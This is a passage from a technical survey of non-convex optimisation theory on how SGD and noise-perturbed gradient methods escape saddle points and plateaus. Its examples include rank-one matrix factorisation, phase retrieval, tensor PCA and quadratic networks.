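| Jin and colleagues, 2017 | None | Exact gradient plus occasional random displacements | 1 − δ | ε^(−2) |
| Daneshmand and colleagues, mostly GD | Noise along the downward eigenvector | Occasional SGD steps | 1 − δ, steps grow like 1/δ² | ε^(−2), for curvature of order ε^(2/5) |
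| Daneshmand and colleagues, plain SGD | Noise along the downward eigenvector | Sampling noise | High probability | ε^(−10), for curvature of order ε |
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | Lipschitz sample gradients | Sampling noise plus added noise | 1 − δ | ε^(−4) |
| Fang and colleagues | Dispersive noise, or none if noise is added once per block | Sampling noise | 1 − δ | ε^(−3.5) |
| Pemantle; Brandière and Duflo; Mertikopoulos and colleagues | Noise along unstable directions, shrinking steps | Sampling noise | 1 | No bound |

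### Private training and unbounded curvature

*Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) extends these escape arguments to differentially private training, which adds noise to hide the contribution of any one person's data. Each attempt to descend from a saddle succeeds with probability at least ⅛, so 35 independent attempts bring the failure probability below 1%. The proof bounds the number of saddles a run can encounter by dividing the total possible decrease in loss by the decrease per escape. It then divides the allowed failure probability among those saddles.

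Every step count in the table assumes fixed Lipschitz constants over the whole space. The scalar factorised loss has no such constants because its curvature is unbounded. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) relaxes this assumption. It keeps the thin-set argument with added noise, which still works because comparing two runs requires smoothness bounds only near the current saddle. The constants then depend on the loss at the starting point, so a run that starts where the loss is high may need a smaller step size.

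## Rank-one matrix factorisation from any starting point

A factorised loss has no Lipschitz constants that hold over the whole space, but a proof can manage without them if it first shows that the iterate stays bounded. Liu and colleagues do this for the loss

L(x, y) = ½‖xyᵀ − M‖²,

where M = uvᵀ, and u and v are unit vectors with d₁ and d₂ entries. (In the scalar model, u and v stood for the sum and difference of the factors.) They follow a run from an arbitrary start, past the saddles, to one particular minimum up to sign.

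At a saddle, one factor is zero and the other is perpendicular to its target, for example y = 0 with x perpendicular to u. The downward curvature is 1 at the origin, which is one of these saddles, and weaker at the others. When y = 0, it is (√(‖x‖⁴ + 4) − ‖x‖²)/2, which is about 0.1 at ‖x‖² = 10 and approaches zero as x gets longer. The strict-saddle property therefore fails because no positive constant bounds the curvature from below at every saddle, as well as because the minima form a curve.

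The minima are the points (αu, v/α) for any nonzero α. The Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue along the curve of minima, and its other eigenvalues are α² + α⁻², α² and α⁻². Leaving out the zero, the condition number (the largest curvature divided by the smallest) is

max(α⁴, α⁻⁴) + 1.

It is 2 at the balanced minima, where α is 1 or −1, and 257 at α = 4.

The algorithm, perturbed GD, draws Gaussian vectors ξ₁ and ξ₂ at each step and updates (x, y) using the gradient at (x + ξ₁, y + ξ₂). Assume for now that ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same mean squared length, σ². In the scalar model, a step from the origin changes x by η(1 − ξ₁ξ₂)ξ₂, so the injected noise persists there. The theorem doesn't cover sampling noise, which can vanish at the origin in a factorised model, as it does in the deep linear networks discussed later.

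### Why the noise favours balanced minima

Perturbed GD is SGD on a smoothed loss, which is the average of L(x + ξ₁, y + ξ₂) over the noise. In the scalar model, the product (x + ξ₁)(y + ξ₂) has mean xy and variance σ²x² + σ²y² + σ⁴. The smoothed loss is therefore

½(1 − xy)² + ½σ²(x² + y²) + ½σ⁴.

The middle term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Along the curve xy = 1, it equals σ²/2 times the curvature across the valley, because a given perturbation raises the loss more where the valley is narrow. With σ = 0.1, the term is 0.080 at (4, ¼) and 0.010 at (1, 1).

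The same formula holds for vectors, with squared lengths in place of x² and y². Weight decay removes every saddle except the origin, because a long factor perpendicular to its target shrinks towards zero. It also reduces the downward curvature at the origin from 1 to 1 − σ². Only two minima remain, at √(1 − σ²)·(u, v) and its negative.

If ξ₁ has γ² times the mean squared length of ξ₂, the minima satisfy ‖x‖ = γ‖y‖ instead. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 30 matrix, with 100 runs per setting. Perturbed GD reached the ratio ‖x‖/‖y‖ set by the noise regardless of the scale of the random start, and also when x had half the step size of y. With those step sizes, GD without noise ended near a ratio of √½. With equal step sizes, it ended with roughly equal norms when the start was small, but the ratio varied widely when the start was larger.

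Ordinary weight decay with coefficient σ² would give the same minima without any randomness. The randomness matters at the origin, where weight decay has zero gradient and cannot move the iterate.

### Keeping the iterate bounded

Let N(t) be ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² after t steps. Suppose that N(0) ≤ 1/σ². While N stays below 2/σ², its expected next value satisfies

E[N(t+1) | F(t)] ≤ (1 − 2ησ²)N(t) + η + η²C.

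The factor 1 − 2ησ² comes from weight decay. The exact gradient lengthens the iterate only when ‖x‖‖y‖ is below 1, and in that case it adds at most η to N. The last term bounds the squared length of the update. The gradient is cubic in the iterate, whose length can be as large as √2/σ, so C is of order σ⁻⁶.

If η is small enough, N therefore drifts towards about 1/(2σ²). To show that N stays below 2/σ², the proof subtracts 1/σ² from it and divides by (1 − 2ησ²)ᵗ. The result is a supermartingale as long as the bound has held so far, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it can rise. The proof multiplies the process by an indicator that becomes zero when the bound fails, instead of freezing the process at that point.

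### Escape from the saddle

Write a for x·u and b for y·v. These are the overlaps without the usual normalisation, and at a minimum ab = 1. The remaining parts of x and y are perpendicular to u and v, and they must shrink. Let p be the squared length of the perpendicular part of x. Then

E[p(t+1) | F(t)] ≤ (1 − 2ησ²)p(t) + η²C,

and the same holds for y. The exact gradient also shrinks the perpendicular part of x, but at a rate proportional to ‖y‖², which may be close to zero. The proof therefore relies on weight decay alone.

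Markov's inequality then shows that, in a block of (1/(ησ²))·log(8/(Cη)) steps, p falls below ηC/σ² with probability at least ¼. After 17 blocks, the probability that this has not happened is below 1%. Azuma–Hoeffding keeps p below twice that level afterwards. This gives Lemma 4 of the paper: with probability at least 1 − δ, both perpendicular parts have squared length at most 2ηC/σ² from a step of order

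η⁻¹σ⁻² · log(1/η) · log(1/δ)

until a step of order 1/η². Lemma 5 states that, once the perpendicular parts are this small, ab reaches ¼ within another period of the same order and stays above it. At every saddle ab is zero, so such a run has left them all behind.

To prove Lemma 5, Liu and colleagues follow the sum a + b. Let q be the squared length of the perpendicular part of y. The expected value of the sum after one step is

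(1 + η(1 − σ² − ab))·(a + b) − η(qa + pb).

While ab is below about ½, the first factor is at least about 1 + η/2. The last term is small because p and q are small. The mean of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the mean, so

E|a(t+1) + b(t+1)| ≥ (1 + η/2)·|a(t) + b(t)| − 4η²C/σ⁴.

This inequality guarantees growth only when |a + b| exceeds the noise floor f = 8ηC/σ⁴. Subtracting f from both sides gives

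E[|a(t+1) + b(t+1)| − f] ≥ (1 + η/2)·(|a(t) + b(t)| − f).

The excess over the floor thus grows by a factor of at least about 1 + η/2 per step on average. If it starts at ηC/σ⁴ and the run never leaves the region, its mean would reach 2/σ after (2/η)·log(2σ³/(ηC)) steps. But |a + b| can't exceed 2/σ, because N is at most 2/σ². The run therefore has a positive probability of leaving the region within that many steps.

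Proving that the run gets above the floor takes a separate argument. While ab stays near zero, weight decay shrinks both factors, which brings the run close to the origin. The error term is smaller there, and a single draw of noise has a constant probability of making |a + b| large enough to grow.

Liu and colleagues conclude that, once the run is above the floor, it leaves the region within the stated time with probability 1. This doesn't follow from their argument, because a growing mean shows only that the run isn't certain to stay, and Gaussian noise leaves some chance of staying for any finite number of steps. A bound on the second moment, combined with repeated trials, should give a high-probability bound instead. Near the origin, a + b follows the linear equation for a saddle with one unstable direction, with curvature 1 − σ² and noise variance σ²(1/d₁ + 1/d₂). In the 20 × 30 experiment,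 where η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.075, this equation gives a typical escape time of about 560 steps from the origin.

To rule out a return to the saddle, the proof tracks (ab − 1)². While ab is above ¼, its expected value shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η per step, down to order σ². Applying Azuma–Hoeffding again shows that once ab passes ½, it stays above ¼ for about 1/η² steps.

### Descent and balancing

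In the second phase, perturbed GD behaves much like GD. The contraction of (ab − 1)² brings the iterate into the valley of minima in about η⁻¹·log(1/σ)·log(1/δ) steps. This step count has no factor of σ⁻² because the exact gradient drives the iterate toward the minima.

In the valley, the exact gradient is close to zero and hardly changes the imbalance a² − b², while weight decay multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ησ² per step. The third phase therefore takes about η⁻¹σ⁻²·log(1/η)·log(1/δ) steps. By the end of this phase, (x, y) is close to (u, v) or (−u, −v).

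Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference in speed with the loss (1 − xy)², using η = 0.01, noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each factor, and a start at (3, 5). Both algorithms reached the valley in 30 to 40 steps, by which time x²/y² had fallen from 0.36 to about 0.004. GD stopped there, but with noise the ratio then rose slowly to 1. The imbalance was about 14 on entering the valley, and on this loss weight decay shrinks it by only 0.01% per step, so reducing it to 1 would take about 27,000 steps.

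### Step size and time limit

The phases place different limits on the step size. In the table, ℓ stands for log((d₁ + d₂)/δ)·log(1/δ), and all entries omit constant factors.

| Part of the proof | Steps | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|
| Iterate stays bounded | Holds throughout | σ⁶/ℓ |
| Perpendicular parts shrink | η⁻¹σ⁻²·log(1/η)·log(1/δ) | σ⁸/ℓ |
| Overlaps grow | η⁻¹σ⁻²·log(1/η)·log(1/δ) | σ¹²/ℓ |
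| Descent into the valley | η⁻¹·log(1/σ)·log(1/δ) | σ⁶/ℓ |
| Balancing, to within ε | η⁻¹σ⁻²·log(1/η)·log(1/δ) | σ¹⁰ε |

(The appendix bounds the squared distance by ε, so a distance of ε actually requires σ¹⁰ε² in the last row, along with σ of order ε.)

The high powers of σ come mostly from C. The perpendicular parts settle at a squared length of about ηC/σ², or η/σ⁸, which is small only if η is well below σ⁸. In the escape argument, the corresponding level for the whole iterate is ηC/σ⁶, or η/σ¹², which gives the strictest limit on η for a fixed target ε. In the 20 × 30 experiment, σ¹² is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the step size of 0.01 was about 56,000 times too large for the theorem to apply, even ignoring the logarithmic factors.

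The logarithms appear because Azuma–Hoeffding requires the proof to exclude very large Gaussian draws. The proof excludes runs in which any coordinate of the noise exceeds a threshold at any of about 1/η² steps. This threshold grows with the square roots of log(d₁ + d₂) and log(1/δ).

The same inequality limits the guarantee to 1/η² steps. It allows a failure probability of order η²δ at each step, which adds up to about δ over 1/η² steps. A smaller failure probability per step would extend the guarantee but make the logarithms larger. No choice makes the guarantee permanent, because Gaussian noise will eventually produce a run of draws that carries the iterate out of any bounded neighbourhood of a minimum.

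### What "arbitrary" means here

The starting point can be anywhere, provided the noise is made small enough for it. Because N(0) must be at most 1/σ², a start at distance 10 from the origin requires σ ≤ 0.1, and a start at distance 100 requires σ ≤ 0.01. The limit on the step size then falls from order 10⁻¹² to order 10⁻²⁴.

Within that ball, however, the theorem holds for every starting point, including the saddles and the points from which GD converges to them. The earlier analysis of GD guarantees success only with constant probability from a small random start. Its guarantee about the solution is also weaker, because it only keeps the ratio ‖x‖/‖y‖ between two constants. GD with very small steps preserves ‖x‖² − ‖y‖², so the start must be small to keep the final imbalance small.

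For matrices of rank r, Liu and colleagues analyse only the smoothed loss and don't bound the number of steps. If the noise is weak compared with the smallest nonzero singular value of M, all minima of the smoothed loss have the balance set by the noise, and every other stationary point is a strict saddle. Perturbed GD also reached balanced solutions in their experiments with rank 10.

### Langevin noise

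Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics injects stronger noise than SGD. It adds a Gaussian displacement proportional to √η to each SGD step, whereas the noise in SGD moves the iterate by an amount proportional to η. Over 1/η steps, the accumulated variance of the Langevin noise does not shrink with η.

Chen, Du and Tong (2019), in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound how long this algorithm takes to first reach an approximate stationary point. One of their examples is the loss ‖XXᵀ − M‖², where X is an m × r matrix and each sample measures one random linear combination of the entries of XXᵀ − M. They assume that ‖M‖ and ‖XXᵀ‖ stay below a constant Γ, arguing that a user would abandon an algorithm whose iterates diverge. Liu and colleagues instead prove that the iterates stay bounded.

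With a fixed step size, Langevin dynamics reaches a gradient of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ within

8L(X₀)/(ε²δη)

steps, where L(X₀) is the loss at the start. The theorem also requires η to be at most of order ε²δ/(mrΓ⁵). At the largest such step size, the bound grows like 1/δ², because the proof uses Markov's inequality only once. Since the bound depends on the start only through its loss, which is at most 4Γ² here, repeated trials would replace the powers of 1/δ with log(1/δ).

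At the largest allowed step size, doubling m doubles the bound on the time, because one of the constants in Chen and colleagues' calculation is proportional to mr. They nevertheless describe the time as independent of dimension when M has low rank.

With a fixed step size, their bound for approximate second-order stationary points, which also exclude strong downward curvature, grows like 1/δ. They correctly describe it as polynomial, but with r and Γ fixed it grows faster than the fortieth power of m. The noise must be strong enough to start an escape but weak enough that the quadratic approximation at the saddle stays accurate until the loss has fallen. Their general theorem keeps the approximation accurate by making the noise extremely small.

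### More columns than the rank

In practice, the rank of M is often unknown, and users over-parameterise by giving the factors more columns than necessary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Regularizes Over-parameterized Rank One Matrix Recovery, Provably*, study an extreme case in which X is a full d × d matrix. They observe a d × d matrix of rank one plus independent errors of variance s² in each entry, and fit XXᵀ to these observations. GD converges to the best positive semidefinite fit to the symmetrised observations, so it fits the errors too, and its mean squared error is of order s². Perturbed GD reduces this to order s²/d.

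The reason is again weight decay. If each column of the perturbation has length ν, the averaged gradient gains a term (2 + 1/d)ν²X. At a minimum of the smoothed loss, this lowers each eigenvalue of XXᵀ by (2 + 1/d)ν², or to zero if it is smaller than that. The errors produce eigenvalues of order s√d, so a ν² of the same order can remove them. The theorem requires s to be at most of order 1/d, which makes the true eigenvalue much larger, so it remains with a small bias.

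Perturbed GD reaches this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ in about η⁻¹·log(1/(ds²))·log(1/δ) steps, and the guarantee again holds for about 1/η² steps. The theorem requires the starting point to have some overlap with the true direction, and a random start has enough overlap with high probability. The theorem is therefore more about the quality of the solution than about escape from the saddle.

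Other ways of adding noise can raise the rank. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, consider matrix sensing, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of random linear measurements. They tested the 2017 algorithm of Jin and colleagues, which displaces the iterate itself, on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. The algorithm converged quickly when X had three columns, but with four it settled on a matrix of higher rank, with a large error.

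A random displacement has a component along the downward direction, but also components that raise the rank. Ma and colleagues calculate that a run may need about ε^(−3/2) displacements of size ε/L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Together they could move the iterate ε^(−1/2)/L away from the low-rank matrices, a distance that grows as the target ε shrinks. In the 2022 algorithm, by contrast, the perturbation changes only the point at which the gradient is computed, and on average it shrinks the iterate's components along the unwanted directions.

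Ma and colleagues keep the displacements but make them tiny. They prove that a displacement of any radius γ > 0 is enough to escape, and that the total number of steps grows only like log⁴(1/γ). At the linear saddle with η = 0.01 and curvature 1, for example, a displacement takes about 3,450 steps to grow from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1, only five times as many as from 0.001.

GD itself must not raise the rank either. For a loss that depends only on XXᵀ, each GD step multiplies X from the left by a matrix, so it can't increase X's rank. But if X is only approximately low-rank, the small component outside the low-rank set may grow. Ma and colleagues call its growth rate the deviation rate and show that it depends on the curvature in that direction. Their general theorem requires this rate to be at most about 1/(ηT) over a run of T steps and the starting point to be close to the low-rank set, such as a very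 small X. For over-parameterised matrix sensing, they prove that these conditions hold and that the error falls at a nearly linear rate.

In their experiments on several such problems, a radius of 10⁻¹⁵ was enough. This is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, and they suggest that rounding gives ordinary GD a similar push. Rounding cannot provide this push when GD starts at exactly X = 0, because every entry of the computed gradient is exactly zero there.

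## Finding a hidden direction in high dimension

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering a vector from the squares of its projections. It arises in X-ray crystallography and astronomical imaging, where detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. In the real-valued version, each sample consists of a vector a with d independent standard Gaussian entries and the number y = (a·v)², where v is a hidden unit vector. The model predicts (a·w)² for a unit vector w, and SGD minimises the loss ½((a·w)² − y)². Since y = aᵀ(vvᵀ)a, each y is a random linear combination of the entries of vvᵀ, so phase retrieval is another rank-one matrix problem. Both v and −v are equally good answers.

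Averaged over a, the loss is

L(w) = 2(1 − m²),

where m = w·v is the overlap. Wherever m is neither 0 nor ±1, the loss slopes towards a solution, so there are no bad local minima. The difficulty is that in high dimension almost all of the sphere is nearly flat.

### Random starts and the plateau

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so for a uniformly random direction each averages 1/d, and so does the squared component along v. The overlap is therefore typically about 1/√d. With d = 10,000 it is about 0.01, the average loss is 1.9998 out of a maximum of 2, and the gradient has length 0.04. The chance that a random start has an overlap above ½ shrinks exponentially with d, so drawing more starts cannot replace training.

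At overlap m = 0 the gradient vanishes. The loss curves downwards along v, with curvature 4, and is flat in every other direction on the sphere, so these points are strict saddles with one unstable direction. In *Escaping mediocrity*, Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) compare the landscape to a flat golf course with a single hole. The bad region is the band |m| < r for a fixed r, such as ½.

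### Drift and martingale

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse online (or one-pass) SGD, which uses each sample for a single step. The number of steps then equals the number of samples. After each step the algorithm rescales w to length 1. Their results cover problems in which the average loss is a function φ(m) of the overlap that decreases as m rises from 0 to 1. Near m = 0, and before rescaling, one step gives

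m(t+1) ≈ m(t) − ηφ′(m(t)) − ηξ(t),

where ξ(t) is the component of the gradient noise along v. The accumulated φ′ terms are the drift, and the accumulated noise is a martingale.

On the plateau, a single step is nearly all noise. In phase retrieval with d = 10,000, the drift at a typical start is 0.04η, while the noise ηξ has a standard deviation of 6.9η. But the total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the typical size of the total noise grows only as the square root of that number, so the drift becomes as large as the noise after about 3d steps.

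The strength of the drift depends on how flat φ is at zero. Ben Arous and colleagues define the *information exponent* k as the order of the lowest nonzero derivative of φ at m = 0. For phase retrieval, φ(m) = 2(1 − m²), so k = 2. Near zero, the drift is proportional to ηm^(k−1).

The proof follows a run with positive starting overlap between two stopping times. One is the step at which the overlap first falls to half its starting value, and the other is the step at which it first reaches r. Between them the overlap is large enough for the drift to outweigh the shrinkage caused by rescaling. If η is small enough, Doob's maximal inequality also keeps the accumulated noise below a tenth of m(0) for all T steps at once. With high probability, therefore,

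m(t) ≥ ½m(0) + cη Σ m(j)^(k−1)

until one of the stopping times or step T, where c > 0 is a constant and j runs from 0 to t − 1. After the first step the right-hand side exceeds ½m(0), so the overlap cannot reach its lower limit first. The proof can then drop that stopping time, and only has to find when the right-hand side reaches r.

### Sample counts for each information exponent

For k = 1 the sum grows by a constant amount per step, and the overlap reaches r within order 1/η steps.

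For k = 2 the overlap grows like compound interest. Write a for ½m(0) and suppose that m(j) ≥ a(1 + cη)ʲ for every j below t. Summing the geometric series gives

m(t) ≥ a + cη·a·((1 + cη)ᵗ − 1)/(cη) = a(1 + cη)ᵗ.

This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. The bound reaches r after about (1/(cη))·log(2r/m(0)) steps. With m(0) = 1/√d, the logarithm is ½log d plus a constant. The log d factor in the sample count comes from the time exponential growth takes to multiply the overlap by √d.

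For k ≥ 3 the growth rate itself rises with the overlap, and a similar comparison gives

m(t) ≥ a / (1 − (k − 2)cηa^(k−2)t)^(1/(k−2)).

The denominator reaches zero after on the order of d^((k−2)/2)/η steps. Most of this time passes near the starting point. For example, when k = 3, the bound takes half of the time to double.

The noise limits the step size η. After T steps, the martingale has a typical size of order η√T, which must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. A larger η shortens the run, but because T scales as 1/η, the noise η√T grows like √η. Substituting each running time for T in the condition that η√T stay below 1/√d gives the largest safe step size and the number of samples.

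| k | Drift near zero | Steps | Largest step size | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 1/η | 1/d | d |
| 2 | Proportional to m | log(d)/η | 1/(d·log d) | d·log² d |
| 3 or more | Proportional to m^(k−1) | d^((k−2)/2)/η | d^(−k/2) | d^(k−1) |

The entries omit constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithms. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that SGD cannot leave the plateau with far fewer than d samples for k = 1, d·log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 3, they assume that the step size η satisfies the noise condition. If η can be as large as order 1/d, their proof rules out only sample counts below about d^(k/2).

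The upper-bound theorem shows only that the probability of success tends to 1 as d grows. Doob's inequality gives a poor dependence on the failure probability δ. For k = 2 and a given starting overlap, making δ ten times smaller requires a step ten times smaller, and therefore ten times as many samples. Repeated trials cannot improve this, because the bound doesn't hold when the starting overlap is close to zero.

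Small changes to a problem can change k. In a *single-index model*, the output is f(a·v) plus noise for some known function f. For Gaussian a and squared loss, k is the lowest degree among the nonconstant Hermite polynomials in f's expansion. The Hermite polynomials begin 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x. The ReLU and sigmoid functions have k = 1, and x² and the absolute value have k = 2. The function x³ also has k = 1, because it equals (x³ − 3x) + 3x, but x³ − 3x alone has k = 3. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 samples for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x. Separating two symmetric Gaussian clusters has k = 2 if the clusters are equally common and k = 1 otherwise.

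Fitting the wrong f can also prevent SGD from escaping. If the model's second Hermite coefficient has the opposite sign to the true one, and both first coefficients are zero, then m = 0 becomes a local minimum of the average loss, and SGD does not leave it in polynomial time.

### The step-size limit in phase retrieval

For phase retrieval, Arnaboldi and colleagues calculate the growth rate exactly in the limit of high dimension. Write η = h/d. The gradient from one sample has a mean squared length of about 48d, and almost all of it is perpendicular to v. A step therefore lengthens w by a factor of about 1 + 24h²/d, and rescaling shrinks the overlap by the same factor. The drift raises the overlap by a factor of 1 + 4h/d, so the net factor is

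1 + 4h(1 − 6h)/d.

The overlap shrinks on average when h is above 1/6, no matter how long the run is. It grows fastest at h = 1/12, by a factor of 1 + 1/(6d) per step.

With d = 10,000, raising the overlap from 0.01 to ½ then takes about 6d·log 50, or 235,000 steps. Accounting for slower growth as the overlap rises increases the estimate to 243,000. Another 150,000 steps bring the overlap to 0.99. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 2 the share of samples used after leaving the plateau tends to zero, but for k = 2 it falls only like 1/log d.

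If errors in y have variance s², the best step size falls to h = 1/(12 + s²). SGD with that step size settles at a loss s²/(6 + s²) above the minimum. For s = 1 this excess is 0.14, so it makes sense to reduce the step size once SGD has left the plateau.

A step size of 1/(12d) is larger than allowed by the analysis that gives d·log² d, which requires the total noise over the run to stay below the starting overlap. Noise matters less the later it arrives, as in the linear equation for a saddle, and weighting it accordingly removes the extra factor of log d. Ben Arous and colleagues also expect d·log d to be the true threshold in a related tensor problem with k = 2.

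### Several hidden directions

Tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA) gives an example for every k ≥ 2. Each sample is a tensor of order p, and each of its entries is a product of p coordinates of v plus independent noise. The average loss is proportional to −mᵖ, so k = p.

*Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024) extends the problem to r perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_r with strengths λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_r. This is a *multi-index model*, meaning that the data depend on several hidden directions. SGD trains r perpendicular unit vectors x₁, …, x_r, and the proof has to track all r² overlaps m_ij = v_i·x_j. Each overlap is about 1/√d at a random start.

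While the overlaps are small, they hardly affect each other, and each drifts upwards at a rate proportional to λ_iλ_j·m_ij^(p−1). For p ≥ 3, the comparison for a single direction gives an escape time inversely proportional to

λ_iλ_j·m_ij(0)^(p−2).

The pair with the largest positive score escapes first. Suppose this pair is v₁ and x₂. Because the hidden directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the x_j, aligning x₂ with v₁ forces x₂ away from the other hidden directions and the other x_j away from v₁. The other overlaps in that pair's row and column therefore become small, and the pair with the largest score among the rest escapes next. The paper calls this *sequential elimination*.

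For example, take p = 3, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, and measure the starting overlaps in units of 1/√d.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | overlap 0.5, score 2.0 | overlap 1.8, score 3.6 |
| v₂ | overlap 1.2, score 2.4 | overlap 0.3, score 0.3 |

Here x₂ finds v₁ first, and x₁ is left to find v₂. SGD recovers both directions, but in swapped order.

Recovery up to such a reordering succeeds with probability tending to 1 when the number of samples is well above d^(p−2)·log d. The exponent is one lower than for a single direction in the 2020 paper because the signal in each sample is √d times stronger here. Recovery in the right order needs well-separated strengths. For p = 3, the theorem guarantees the right order with 90% probability if each strength is about 145 times the next. This much separation is not necessary, but some matters because the random starting overlaps can easily differ by a factor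 of ten.

For p = 2, the score does not depend on the starting overlaps, and the order in which SGD recovers the hidden directions depends on their strengths. If the strengths are equal, any rotation of the hidden directions fits equally well, and SGD recovers only the subspace they span.

### Phase retrieval from any start

None of these guarantees covers a single-direction run that starts at overlap exactly zero. Like the analysis of Alecton, the 2020 paper bounds the noise only from above, so the noise along v may vanish and leave such a run at zero forever. A run that starts at negative overlap can also get stuck at zero when k ≥ 3 is odd, because the drift carries the overlap up to zero and vanishes there.

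In phase retrieval, the noise along v does not vanish at zero overlap. Tan and Vershynin use this to prove convergence from every starting point in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval* (2019). Their loss is ½(|a·w| − |a·v|)², which also has k = 2. The measurements are exact, each a has length √d, and the algorithm doesn't rescale w. With η = 1/d, each step moves w to the nearest point where |a·w| = |a·v|.

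The squared length of w and the component s of w along v are enough to describe the process. On average, each step closes a fraction 1/d of the gap between the squared length and 1. Once the squared length is close to 1, each step multiplies a small s on average by 1 + (4/π − 1)/d, or about 1 + 0.27/d.

The proof divides a run at three stopping times:

- when the squared length is within log(d)/√d of 1
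- when |s| reaches a fixed constant
- when the distance from a solution falls below another constant

The hard part of the proof covers the steps before |s| reaches its constant. When |s| is about 1/√d, drift and noise have effects of the same size, so the proof cannot treat noise as a small error and needs a lower bound on how far the noise spreads the iterate. Tan and Vershynin group the steps into blocks of d^(2/3)·log d steps. Within a block, s hardly moves, and the sum of the steps is close to Gaussian. They construct a simpler process that has nearly Gaussian steps and tends to be closer to zero than s is. Bounds on the second and fourth moments of this simpler process, together with the Paley–Zygmund inequality, show that |s| reaches the constant within order d·log d steps with positive probability.

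Overall, SGD comes close to v or −v within order

d·(log d + log max(‖w(0)‖, 1))

steps, and from then on the squared error stays below a bound that shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(2d) per step. This happens with probability at least 0.8 − 1/d − C/log d for some constant C. Because the result holds from every start, repeated trials can improve it. If d is large enough for the last two terms to total less than 0.1, four blocks of steps bring the failure probability below 1%, as long as w does not become very long between blocks.

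### Does noise drive the escape?

Tan and Vershynin's proof relies on noise, but Arnaboldi and colleagues conclude that noise does not help SGD leave the plateau. They simulated phase retrieval with d = 3,000, starting many runs from the same point. They compared the escape times with those predicted by a deterministic equation for the overlap and by a stochastic equation that includes the noise. The stochastic equation reproduced the spread between runs, but including the noise hardly changed the predicted escape time.

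The linear equation for a saddle shows how both results can be true. At h = 1/12, the growth rate is 2 per unit of η, and the noise along v has variance 48. The noise therefore acts like a random starting overlap of

√(48η/(2·2)) = 1/√d,

which is exactly the typical overlap of a random start. The table gives the mean number of steps to reach overlap ½ with d = 10,000, according to this equation.

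| Starting overlap | Drift alone | Drift and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 273,000 |
| 0.001 | 373,000 | 273,000 |
| 0.01 | 235,000 | 247,000 |
| Random | 273,000 | 252,000 |

From a typical initial overlap of 0.01, noise delays the escape by about 5%, because it pushes some runs back towards zero. From an initial overlap of 0.001, noise shortens the escape by 100,000 steps, and about 8% of random starts have an overlap of 0.001 or less. Averaged over random starts, noise makes the escape about 8% faster. This relative speedup shrinks like 1/log d, because noise changes the escape time by an amount proportional to d, while the total time grows like d·log d.

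Drift therefore sets the escape time from most random starts, and noise matters mainly for starts unusually close to zero. Arnaboldi and colleagues acknowledge that a solution of their deterministic equation stays at zero forever if it starts there. In an appendix, they use the stochastic equation to calculate the mean exit time from zero.

But noise also affects the deterministic equation through the factor 1 − 6h, which comes from the noise perpendicular to v and forces the step size down to order 1/d. With exact gradients of the average loss, a step size of 0.1 would raise the overlap from 0.01 to ½ in about a dozen steps. Each of those steps would need far more than one sample, so the step counts are not a fair comparison of computation. They do show that the plateau takes hundreds of thousands of steps to cross because noise keeps the steps small.

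### Wider networks

More neurons can reduce the noise. Arnaboldi and colleagues replace (a·w)² with the average of (a·w_i)² over p neurons, each with a weight vector of length 1. At the best step size for each width, and with exact measurements, the number of samples needed to escape is

d·(½ + 1/(2p) + 2/p²)

times a logarithm that changes little with p. The factor multiplying d falls from 3 for one neuron to 1.25 for two and 0.57 for ten, and it cannot fall below ½. Extra width therefore saves at most a factor of six. In the limit of high d, all of this saving comes from the step size. Averaging makes the prediction errors less variable and less dependent on any one neuron, so SGD can take larger steps before rescaling cancels the drift. In simulations with 20 and 50 neurons, training the output weights as well did not change the escape time, although it changed what happened afterwards.

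Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, generate the data with a similar network of p* neurons and let the lengths of the trained vectors vary. Starting from length 1, the squared lengths soon settle at p/(p + 2). This lowers the loss without aligning any neuron with the target, and SGD is then on the plateau. For small step sizes, each overlap between a trained neuron and a target neuron grows exponentially at rate

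8/(pp*),

with time measured as the step size multiplied by the number of samples per dimension.

The factor 1/p appears because the output is an average, which divides each neuron's gradient by p. Raising the step size in proportion to p would cancel it, but nothing similar cancels 1/p*, so a target with three neurons takes about three times as long as one with a single neuron. The trained neurons do not affect each other's alignment on the plateau. The paper gives a positive rate of 16/(p(p + 2)) for overlaps between them, but the sign is negative in its fuller equations, so these overlaps shrink.

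Extra neurons then help mainly by providing more random starts, since the neuron with the largest initial overlap escapes first. With 100 neurons and one target, the largest overlap is about 2.7/√d. For d = 10,000, this reduces the logarithm in the escape time from 3.9 to 2.9, about a quarter. Bocchi and colleagues likewise conclude that over-parameterisation speeds up escape only modestly.

### Two layers at different scales

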